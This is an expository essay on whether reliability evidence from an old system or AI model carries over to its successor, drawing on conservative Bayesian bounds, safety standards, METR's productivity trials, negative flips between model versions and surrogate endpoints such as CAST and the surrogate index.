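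No number of passed tests can bring the bound below 0.001. The assessor has said only that the old system is at least that good and the new one is no worse, so both may be exactly at that limit. The bound can go lower if the assessor can say more about how good the old system might be. In a related example, an assessor who also gives the old system a 50% chance of being perfect gets a bound of 0.000037 after 10,000 tests without a failure. Perfection is plausible for a short program that shuts down a reactor, but not for a language model that proposes molecules or research ideas.

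The value of c is also hard to justify. Littlewood and colleagues know of no real assessment in which anyone had estimated it. A repair can introduce a new fault, and a component that meets its specification better can make the whole system worse if the specification was wrong. A developer could estimate c from past replacements. If all values of c seem equally likely at first and n replacements were all no worse than what they replaced, the probability that the next one will be no worse is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 92% after ten such replacements, and reaching 99% would take 98.

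### Why the old system's distribution is an optimistic prior

An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might take their beliefs about the old system's failure probability as the prior and update them with tests of the new system. Littlewood and colleagues prove that the result can be too optimistic once the new system starts passing tests, even though the prior gives it no credit for its improvements.

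Suppose the old system fails on either 0.1% or 10% of demands, with equal probability, and the new one passes 100 tests. If the assessor assumes the new system has one of the same two failure rates, the tests practically rule out 10%, because a system with that failure rate would pass all 100 tests less than once in 30,000 attempts. The expected failure probability falls to 0.10%.

However, if the new system is no worse than the old one, its bad possibility could also be a 1% failure rate instead of 10%. Its remaining faults would then be harder to find by testing. A system that fails on 1% of demands has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, so the assessor can't rule it out. With 1% as the bad possibility, the expected failure probability after the tests is 0.36%, more than three times as high.

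The error from treating the new system like the old one grows as clean tests accumulate. In one of the paper's examples, the old system's failure probability is uncertain but averages about 0.001. After 10,000 clean tests, treating the two systems alike gives an expected failure probability of 0.000083, while the worst case in which the new system is still no worse than the old one gives 0.000138. After 100,000 tests the figures are 0.000009 and 0.000026, so the seemingly cautious calculation is too low by a factor of about three if the worst case holds.

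The same mistake is easy to make with AI models. A company may start by assuming that a new model has the old one's error rate, then lower the estimate as the new model passes its tests. If the developers removed the common errors and left the rare ones, the tests will find few errors, and the company will become confident too quickly.

### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extended the method to questions a regulator might ask, such as whether the new system's failure rate is below a required limit. One of its examples is a self-driving car that has driven safely in one city and is about to start in another. The car's maker wants to be 95% confident that it causes less than one fatal event per 100 million miles, and is already 90% confident that it meets a goal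 a hundred times stricter. Without any record from the first city, reaching 95% confidence would take 75.5 million miles without a fatality in the second.

Safe miles in the first city can reduce this requirement, in some cases to zero, but only up to a point. If the maker is 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, confidence in the car's safety there peaks at roughly 500 million safe miles in the first city. Every additional safe mile in the first city then lowers that confidence.

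The reason is that the maker hasn't said where the remaining 5% of doubt lies. In the worst case, it lies where the car is almost perfect in the first city but just misses the required limit in the second. More safe miles in the first city make this case more likely, because they make it more likely that the car is almost perfect there. A very short record can also do harm. In the worst case for a short record, the car is safest in the second city if it is terrible in the first, and a single safe mile in the first city rules out the worst possible performance there.

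The wording of the premise therefore matters as much as the number. Someone might be 95% confident that a new system is better because systems built by the new method have beaten systems built by the old one in 95% of comparisons. But if this particular old system turns out to be exceptionally good, as when a developer is replacing its best model, that statistic is little help in judging whether the new one can match it.

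Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the problem with a stronger premise, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor has to be equally confident that the new system is no worse whatever the old system's true failure probability is. If ε is the stricter goal, q the required limit and n the number of tests the new system has passed, an endless clean record of the old system then brings the confidence that the new one meets the limit to at least

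c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ]

This holds when c is higher than the assessor's initial confidence that the systems meet the goal. Before any tests of the new system, n is zero and the formula gives c. So even an unlimited record of the old system guarantees no more confidence in the new one than the assessor had in the improvement.

With the numbers from the self-driving example and c at 95%, the old record raises the initial confidence from 90% to 95%. After the new system drives 100 million safe miles, confidence is 98% with the old record and 96% without it. The old record is most useful in the first months after a change, when the new system has little record of its own.

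The stronger premise is reasonable when engineers leave a system unchanged and add an independent safety monitor. The new system then fails only on demands where the old one would have failed too, unless the monitor causes a failure. A company could make this argument if it kept its AI model and added a separate program to catch dangerous errors, but not if it installed a newly trained model, because the new model may fail on cases the old one handled well.

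*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much new testing an old record can replace. Its example is a self-driving car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will continue there in spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of driving situations in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, so the researchers assume 90% confidence that the car will be at least as safe after the change. The company wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one in a thousand driving scenarios.

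If the car has completed 200 scenarios without failure in the warmer months, confidence in this claim is 84%. Adding a record of 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 90%. Overall, 1,000 old scenarios can replace an estimated 120 or so new ones, but the benefit levels off, so another 1,000 would replace fewer.

The ratio of about eight to one comes from one set of assumptions, and the paper omits the proof of its main result. The car also runs the same software throughout. Only the driving conditions change, and the company can measure them from weather and traffic data. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The ratio can't be applied to a change of model because there is no comparable count of difficult situations to show whether a newly trained model is safer than the old one.

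### Proven-in-use rules

Industrial safety standards mostly avoid these calculations by limiting what may change. In a proven-in-use argument, a company relies on a product's past operation instead of making the full safety case again. According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts past operation as evidence only when the system and its conditions of use are identical.

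Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, derive similar conditions from the mathematics. Because the usual calculation assumes a constant failure rate, the product has to stay the same and the environment has to be typical of its future use. The company has to record every failure and how long each unit was in service. They conclude that a product usually counts as a different one after a bug fix.

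The standards also set minimum amounts of experience. For level 1, the least demanding of four safety levels, IEC 61508 requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. This matches the formula 3/λ for a limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The 2003 edition of EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling, recommends a million hours and at least two years of experience for levels 3 and 4. By the same formula, a million hours without failure shows only that the rate is below three per million hours. Level 3 allows at most one per ten million hours, so this record can't establish the required safety on its own.

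| Rule | What may change | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, electronic safety systems | nothing, in the system or its use | 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for level 1 |
| EN 50129, railway signalling (2003) | minor details, if documented | a million hours and at least two years for levels 3 and 4 |
| French railway law | the system | safety at least equivalent to that before the change |
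| FDA premarket notification, medical devices | the device | substantial equivalence to a device already on the market |

The Therac-25 accidents show why the standards are strict. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours by the day before the first accident, only a sixth of what level 1 requires. One of the faults appeared only if an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice, so the early record came partly from operators who were too slow to trigger it.

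In the other case, engineers put the same software to a new use. They installed the Ariane 4 rocket's navigation unit in Ariane 5 and tested it less because it had worked well before. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. On its first flight, in June 1996, this produced a number too large for the software to convert, both navigation computers shut down, and the rocket was lost.

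Salako and colleagues nevertheless consider the identical-system rule too harsh. A small change rarely ruins a reliable system, so the old record is still relevant, though less so. This objection is good for a repaired valve controller or a car that moves to a similar city, but weaker for a newly trained AI model, because the developer has changed the part that determines the system's behaviour and can't list how that behaviour differs.

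AI models would have trouble meeting the rules even without a replacement. A strict assessor would start a new record whenever a provider changed a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2. A thousand copies of a model would accumulate a million hours in six weeks, but EN 50129 recommends two years of experience, which is longer than GPT-5's planned availability in OpenAI's API.

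## What changes between one model generation and the next

Four things may have changed by the time the outcome of an AI model's work arrives: the model, the tools around it, the tasks and users it attracts, and the real-world conditions people judge its work against. Each can affect the success rate, but people tend to attribute the whole change to the model.

### Four sources of change

A model may change even between releases, as GPT-5.2 may have. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests how well models apply rules that have exceptions. Several of its results failed to replicate six weeks later with the same prompts and test software, although no provider had announced a new version. This evidence is weak because models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and because the paper promotes its own rule engine as the remedy.

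Tools determine what a model can access and do. If a laboratory connects its AI system to ten years of unpublished measurements, the system will probably suggest better molecules, even though the model is the same.

Users bring harder work to a model they trust. Suppose that 80% of the tasks people give an old model are easy and 20% are hard, and that it succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, for an overall success rate of 80%. Its successor succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 55% of hard ones. People therefore give it harder work, and 70% of its tasks are now hard, so its overall rate is 67%. The new model has a lower overall rate even though it is better at both kinds of task. An evaluator who knows how hard each task was can correct for this by applying the old mix of tasks to the new model's success rates, which gives 87%.

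The problems users report also change. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examines faults that users reported in open-source models. Wrong behaviour, as opposed to crashes and similar faults, made up 20.8% of the reports for the first Qwen model and 40.1% for Qwen2.5. The higher share doesn't show that Qwen2.5 behaved worse, since users have to get a model running before they can notice that it misbehaves.

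The standard of comparison also changes. A drug has to compete with the treatments available when its trials end, so a molecule that would have been a clear advance in 2021 may add little by 2029. If models are compared with people, the people may become faster or slower at the same work over the years.

These changes can offset each other. A success rate that stays at 60% for two years may mean that nothing has changed, or that a better model has been getting harder tasks.

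### The cost of drift

Suppose the true success rate rises by d percentage points a month, from whatever mixture of causes. The newest output with a known outcome is D months old. An evaluator who uses all outputs from the W months before that point averages over ages from D to D + W, so the average output is D + W/2 months old. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is too low by

d(D + W/2)

If the rate is falling, the estimate is too high by the same amount.

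With a drift of one point a month, a delay of 24 months and a window of six months, the gap is 27 points. If the evaluator gets 20 cases a month, the window holds 120. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/120), or about 4.6 points. Ten times as many cases would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points, but the gap would still be 27 because the estimate would still reflect how well the system worked more than two years ago.

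With the same delay and window, drift of only 0.17 points a month, or about two points a year, causes as large an error as sampling does.

Choosing a different window helps little. A shorter window contains fewer but more recent cases, and if outcomes arrived immediately, the best compromise in this example would be about six months. With a 24-month delay, the best window is about two months, but it reduces the typical total error (the root mean square of drift and sampling error) only from 27.4 points to 26.2, because the delay alone accounts for 24 points whatever the window.

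Models are replaced in steps, so the real gap varies. If the rate jumps by six points at each six-monthly release and stays level in between, the gap is 30 points just after a release and shrinks to 24 just before the next. It is widest when customers are deciding whether to adopt the new model. In the extreme case, where conditions change as fast as outcomes arrive, late outcomes alone can't guide decisions, as theorists of repeated choice under delayed feedback have shown.

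### Extrapolating a steady trend

An evaluator who knows that the success rate rises by one point a month can add the missing 27 points. This corrects well for drift if the trend is steady and well measured, but the evaluator usually has to estimate the trend from the same late outcomes.

Suppose the evaluator has two years of matured outcomes, again with 20 cases a month, and fits a straight line to them. The standard error of the slope is about 0.33 points a month. The middle of this record is 36 months old, so projecting the line to the present multiplies that error by 36. This gives the forecast a standard error of about 12 points, or a 95% range of roughly 24 points either way. Extrapolation removes the bias, but this range is too wide for most decisions.

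Ten times as many cases would cut the standard error to about four points, but they wouldn't protect against a change in the trend. If improvement stopped right after the last output with a known outcome, the forecast would be 24 points too high, and the first outcome that could reveal this would take two years to arrive. A straight-line forecast must also fail eventually, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

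Trends across model versions sometimes reverse. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines how often models reach answers to hard science questions through a shortcut instead of valid reasoning. Shortcuts became rarer with each new version of GPT from 5.1 to 5.4, Gemini Pro from 2.5 to 3.1, and Claude Opus from 4.5 to 4.7. They then became more common in Opus 4.8, which also scored lower. An analyst extrapolating from the three earlier Opus versions would have wrongly predicted a further decline in shortcuts in 4.8. A single AI judge assessed each family, so the exact rates are uncertain.

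Other tasks show no steady trend to extrapolate. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested whether models can judge the quality of written software requirements and found that neither of two model families improved consistently from one generation to the next. A newer model could be better on one measure and worse on another.

### METR's productivity trials

Two trials by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, show how quickly the results of a careful study can become outdated. The trials measured how long programmers took to finish a task, an outcome known within hours, but recruiting people, running the trials and analysing the results delayed the findings.

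*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, in which 16 developers worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't appear more productive with AI just by writing longer code or splitting their work into more pieces.

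The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, yet afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing AI output.

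Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their code very well, and their projects were large and complex. The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, and its suggestions were unreliable, so the developers accepted fewer than 44% of them. The trial was too small to test these reasons separately. Several of the reasons concern the developers and their projects, which a new model doesn't replace, but the researchers cautioned that future models might still speed up developers in exactly this setting.

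METR started a second trial in August 2025, a month after it published the first. The 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, worked on more than 800 tasks. Negative figures in the table mean that tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Period | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February to June 2025 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
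| 10 of the same 16 | from August 2025 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | from August 2025 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) described the original group's later result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. The group's estimate had gone from 19% more time to 18% less, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, calls it "essentially unchanged".

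Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither shows a speedup on its own. The evidence that something changed between the trials is stronger. If these are 95% intervals and the estimates are independent, a shift as large as the one from +19% to −18% would occur by chance about one time in 40. However, METR considers the later data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

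More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who were willing, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. The lower pay probably discouraged people as well.

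This kind of selection can hide progress completely. Suppose developers have 100 tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for 50 of them but doesn't help with the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developers withhold from the trial 30 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is only 14%. A better model then cuts the time for those 50 tasks to two hours each, which raises the true saving to 40%. If the developers now withhold 42 of them, the measured saving falls to 11%.

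Other problems arose after the coin flip that determined whether developers could use AI on a task. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran AI agents in the background while they did unrelated work, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the published data to see how much selection might matter. The speedup was 6% overall, but 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. TFD reached an estimate of 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones with the largest gains. These assumptions deliberately favour a large effect, and no reanalysis can measure the speedup on tasks that developers did not submit.

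Developers' performance without AI, the baseline for the comparison, may also have changed. One of the first trial's authors, in a comment that Willison quotes, pointed out that long experience with AI might make developers worse at programming without it. AI would then seem to save more time even if it had not improved.

All four sources of change were therefore present between the two trials. Newer models had come out, more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, the new participants brought smaller and less mature projects, and working without AI had become less natural. The trials can't show how much each contributed. METR could repeat the experiment with a fixed list of tasks, so that developers couldn't withhold any, but the results would apply only to those tasks. It could also assign each developer to work with or without AI throughout, but even more of the keenest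 AI users would refuse to take part.

Surveys avoid the refusals because nobody has to give up AI. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and, as a forecast, 2.5 times for March 2027. The levels are doubtful, since the developers in the first trial overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. The trend could still be right if people exaggerate by the same proportion every year, but nobody has tested this. The respondents also gave all three figures at once, so a general belief in rapid progress could have produced the trend.

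The tasks people choose may also change with the tools. Survey respondents said that AI made them about three times as fast but increased the value of their work by less. METR suspects that people take on extra tasks because AI makes them quick to do, such as building an interactive dashboard that a researcher would otherwise have skipped. Counting the time saved on such tasks would overstate the AI's value.

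### Mistakes that models share

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

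On the first set, this agreement was about seven percentage points higher for models from the same developer and about eight points higher for models with the same basic architecture. On the second, it was only two points higher for models from the same developer. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

Random choice is a low standard, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Some official answers are probably wrong too, and two models that both answer such a question correctly would count as sharing a mistake. This would make accurate models look especially alike. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison that accounts for each model's preference for certain options. On 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and several Claude models still appeared to share some confident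 errors. But the excess over chance was not statistically significant, with as few as 12 questions that both models in a pair had got wrong.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* had already reported this tendency in 2024. All 37 models tested failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and on one of these they all chose the same wrong answer.

A model's known mistakes are sensible things to check for in its successor. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a program that searches for questions a model gets wrong and groups them by meaning. It produced 16 groups for GPT-3.5 and five for GPT-5.2. Some weaknesses had disappeared and others remained, so users have to test the new model to learn which. Because a model and its successor share some mistakes, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent experts.

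### Old successes that the successor fails

A new model can get some cases wrong that the old one got right, although users often assume it won't. Computer vision researchers were already studying these cases in 2020, when *Positive-Congruent Training* called them negative flips.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines five updates of small open models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the newer model failed 25% to 29% of the questions that the older one had answered correctly. The share was 3% to 24% on school mathematics problems and 10% to 25% on two programming tests.

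Many individual results can change even when the average barely moves, as happened in one of these updates, from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 of 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and Qwen3 answered about 63 more. Qwen3 got 365 questions wrong that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, and got about 428 right that Qwen2.5 had missed. More than a quarter of the results changed, while the success rate rose by only two percentage points.

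Luck explains some of this. If the old model knew some answers and picked at random among ten options for the rest, lucky guesses would make up about a sixth of its correct answers. A new model that also guessed on those questions would usually get them wrong, which could account for up to half of the 365 flips. A program is unlikely to pass its tests by luck, so the flips in programming are better evidence of lost ability, although some of those comparisons involve fewer than 20 flips. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are thought to have, and came out between late 2023 and April 2025.

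The old model's record still helps predict individual cases. Qwen3 succeeded on 71% of the questions that Qwen2.5 had got right and 24% of those it had got wrong. The old model's confidence also helped predict which successes the new model would fail to repeat on MMLU-Pro. In random pairs of one success that the new model repeated and one that it didn't, the old model had been less confident about the latter 74% to 84% of the time. On HumanEval, a programming test, the figure was between 44% and 64%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so a company can't rely on the old model's confidence to choose which programming tasks to recheck.

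Small upgrades are not necessarily safer than large ones. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips when the new model is only slightly better, and in some updates the share of negative flips exceeded 60%. Some of the highest shares came from tasks such as summarization, where even a slightly lower score counted as a failure.

### AI judges trained on older answers

Evaluators increasingly use AI models to grade other models' work, and these judges can become outdated too. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models as judges, using three training methods for each. Given one right and one wrong answer to a difficult mathematics problem, the judges had to pick the right one. Some judges trained on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems at the first attempt, and others on answers from newer, stronger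 models, which solved 42% to 50%.

All nine judges trained on older models' answers were less accurate when they graded newer models' answers. Training them on the newer answers instead improved their accuracy on those answers in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. Judges trained on the newer answers also graded the older ones about as well as judges trained on them, and sometimes better. An evaluator comparing two generations should therefore grade both with a judge trained on the later one.

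The experiment separates strength from age less clearly than its terms suggest. The older group includes Ministral-8B, which its version name dates to October 2024, a month after the release of Qwen2.5-7B in the newer group. The judges may have struggled because the stronger models' wrong answers were more convincing, not because those models were newer. Newer models are usually stronger, so evaluators have the same problem either way.

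Kim and colleagues found a related fault in judges that grade answers by comparing them with their own. When such a judge gets a question wrong, it marks the right answer as wrong, so it underrates models more accurate than itself. It also overrates weaker models, particularly those from its own developer, because it accepts mistakes they share. If an evaluator keeps an old judge while the models improve, progress will seem to slow even if it hasn't.

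### What is likelier to carry over

Findings about an old model are more likely to hold for its successor if they depend mostly on something that hasn't been replaced. A 52-week drug trial, for example, takes 52 weeks whichever model designed the molecule, so delays measured on the old model's projects should apply to similar projects that use the new one. People's habits probably also change more slowly than models. Developers who misjudged how much time Claude 3.7 saved them may well misjudge how much its successors save, though METR has not yet repeated that measurement reliably.

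The relative difficulty of cases also tends to carry over to the next model, as the Qwen results show. So an evaluator can be somewhat confident that the successor will do better on the kinds of work that were easy for its predecessor than on those that were hard, without knowing how well it will do on either. If an analyst uses the predecessor's record at reduced weight, the ranking of tasks by difficulty deserves more weight than the success rates.

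Differences between developers may persist as well. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) measures undesirable tendencies in models, such as deferring too readily to people who claim authority. Newer generations scored lower than their predecessors in 26 of 30 comparisons, yet the order of the developers stayed much the same. On deference to authority, Anthropic's oldest model scored lower than most other companies' newest ones. The paper reports a probability of about three in 100,000 that chance alone would produce so many lower scores, but this treats the 30 comparisons as independent. The comparisons come from only four changes of model, and scores would fall in all four by chance one time in 16.

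Explanations of why a model failed are less likely to last, and so are users' fixes. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) tests AI agents on long computer-security tasks. Extra guidance helped Gemini 2.5 Flash get past a stage where it often failed, but made Gemini 3.7 Flash less likely to get that far. Companies accumulate many such instructions while using a model and usually carry them over to the next one. They should first test the new model without them as well, because instructions written to fix a fault the new model doesn't have might worsen its results.

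## Early signals that stand in for late outcomes

A new model has no late outcomes yet, but a company can often measure something about the model's work within days, such as whether a program passes a set of tests or a molecule binds to its target. The company can use this early signal to predict the late outcome. It looks at older models' work whose outcomes are known, calculates how often success followed each signal value, and applies those rates to the new model's signals.

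Suppose that past outputs succeeded 40% of the time if they passed an early test and 5% of the time if they failed it. Half of the old model's outputs passed, so its success rate was 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5%, or 22.5%. A new model's outputs pass 80% of the time. If outputs that pass and fail still succeed at the same rates as before, the new model's success rate will be 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5%, or 33%. The company can make this forecast as soon as it has run the test, perhaps two years before the first outcome.

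The forecast is right only if a pass predicts success equally well for both models. If just 25% of the new model's passes succeed, its true success rate is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 5%, or 21%, which is lower than the old model's even though its test results are much better. That 25% rate would result if 50 of every 80 passes were as likely to succeed as before and the other 30 never succeeded. Even if passes succeed less often than before, the new model is still better as long as more than about 27% of them succeed.

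The link also has sampling error. If the 40% and the 5% come from 60 old passes and 60 old failures, and the company has tested 100 of the new model's outputs, the forecast of 33% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Nearly all of that error comes from the old cases, so testing thousands more new outputs would hardly reduce it. The standard error does not account for the possibility that the link has changed.

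### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice stated the condition for a valid early signal in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Medicine calls such a signal a surrogate endpoint, and Prentice wanted to reserve the name for measurements that give a valid test of whether a treatment affects the true endpoint, usually a disease. In practice, this means that anyone who knows a patient's signal learns nothing more about the patient's risk from knowing which treatment they received. If S is the signal, Y the outcome and W the treatment, the criterion is

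P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

For AI work, W is the model that produced the output. In the example, the criterion holds if 40% of outputs that pass and 5% of outputs that fail later succeed, whichever model produced them.

A signal can predict the old model's outcomes very well and still fail this criterion, because the new model may affect the outcome in a way the signal doesn't measure. For example, the new model may write code that passes the same tests but is harder for people to change later.

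A hidden cause can also make an early signal predict an outcome that the signal doesn't affect. Suppose half of all programs go to careful teams, where 80% pass the test and 60% succeed, and half go to careless teams, where 20% pass and 10% succeed. Within each group, passing makes no difference to success. Overall, though, 50% of the programs that pass the test succeed, compared with 20% of those that fail it, because most of the passing programs belong to careful teams. If a new model's programs all pass, the forecast is 50% success, but the true rate stays at 35%.

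*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes of this kind lead to overestimates of the long-term effect. It also warns of the surrogate paradox, in which the signal can improve while the outcome gets worse. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for hidden causes, but any such correction needs further assumptions.

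### CAST and accelerated approval

The best-known example of a misleading signal comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors with many extra beats from the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so many doctors expected them to save lives.

The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and kept the roughly three-quarters whose extra beats a drug suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo, so everyone in the drug group had already shown the desired signal. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group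 and 16 in the placebo group.

The drugs therefore affected the risk of death in some way that counting extra beats didn't measure, and the investigators could not explain how. Counting the beats in more patients would have made the signal more precise, but it would still have been just as misleading.

Evidence against a link between an early signal and a late outcome also applies only to the cases studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended CAST's result too readily to other heart conditions, although the trial enrolled only people who had had a heart attack within the previous two years.

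Regulators still rely on early signals because waiting also harms patients. Since 1992, the FDA has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases if they improve a signal that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company usually has to confirm the benefit in a later trial. In 2008, for example, the agency approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a shorter delay and no gain in survival, and the FDA revoked the breast cancer approval in 2011.

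The overall record for cancer drugs is mixed. A 2024 review by Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff included 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in 20 of the 46 (43%). The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, in some cases because the drug had improved another early signal in the confirming trial. Ten had been withdrawn and seven were still undecided. Every one of these drugs had passed its early test, so the 43% is a success rate among passes, like the 40% in the example.

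HIV drugs that lower the amount of virus in the blood have generally kept patients alive, and regulators now routinely accept this early signal. The virus causes the disease, and the link between virus levels and survival has held across many drugs that attack the virus in different ways. Similarly, a link between an early signal and a late outcome in AI deserves more trust if it has held across several generations of models than if it was measured on thousands of outputs from a single model.

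### The surrogate index

A single early signal rarely captures everything that matters, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several. The method needs two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and includes who received the treatment and everyone's early signals, but not the outcomes. The second comes from older records and includes both signals and outcomes, but needn't include who was treated.

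They use the older records to predict the outcome Y from the signals S and from background characteristics X, which the treatment can't affect. The prediction is the surrogate index:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group. To compare two models, a company would calculate the average index for each model's outputs and take the difference.

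The method makes three assumptions. The treated and control groups must be comparable once researchers account for background characteristics, which random assignment ensures. Prentice's criterion must hold for the signals taken together. And people with the same signals and characteristics must have the same expected outcomes in the experiment as in the older records. Athey and colleagues call this last assumption comparability and note that earlier work on surrogates had relied on it without stating it.

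They tested the method on GAIN, a Californian job programme for welfare recipients in the 1980s. In Riverside, a trial had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had followed them for nine years. They estimated the link between early and late outcomes from records of 13,725 people in three other places. Over the nine years, the programme raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points. The table shows what analysts would have estimated before the nine years were up.

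| Quarters of data available | Effect on employment so far | Forecast from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while assuming that the effect so far would last gave an estimate nearly twice the true figure. However, Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had all nine years of data. An analyst who stopped at three quarters would have forecast 4.2 points, with a standard error of only 0.4. The nine-year average also includes the first six quarters, so the index didn't have to predict all of it.

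Comparability failed a statistical test at six quarters. People in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record. The forecast was still accurate, probably because a gap that is the same for the treated and control groups cancels when they are compared. Changes that affect two models equally also cancel when a company compares the models on the same tasks. If the company forecasts only the new model's success rate, the forecast keeps the full error from those changes.

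The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Without assuming Prentice's criterion, the six quarters of data are consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so analysts don't have to defend each new index on its own.

### Experience from online platforms

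Online platforms have used early signals on a much larger scale. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed that a change which helps in the short run rarely causes harm in the long run. Netflix, for example, examined 200 experiments and found that in 95% of them, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

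This is encouraging, but two months is only about four times as long as two weeks. When a company uses a one-week test to predict a two-year outcome, the outcome period is about a hundred times as long as the test. Early and late results can also easily agree if most changes have no clear effect at either date.

The cases where early signals mislead often involve quality. Facebook stopped filtering out clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. An AI model's output could likewise please people at first and cause problems later.

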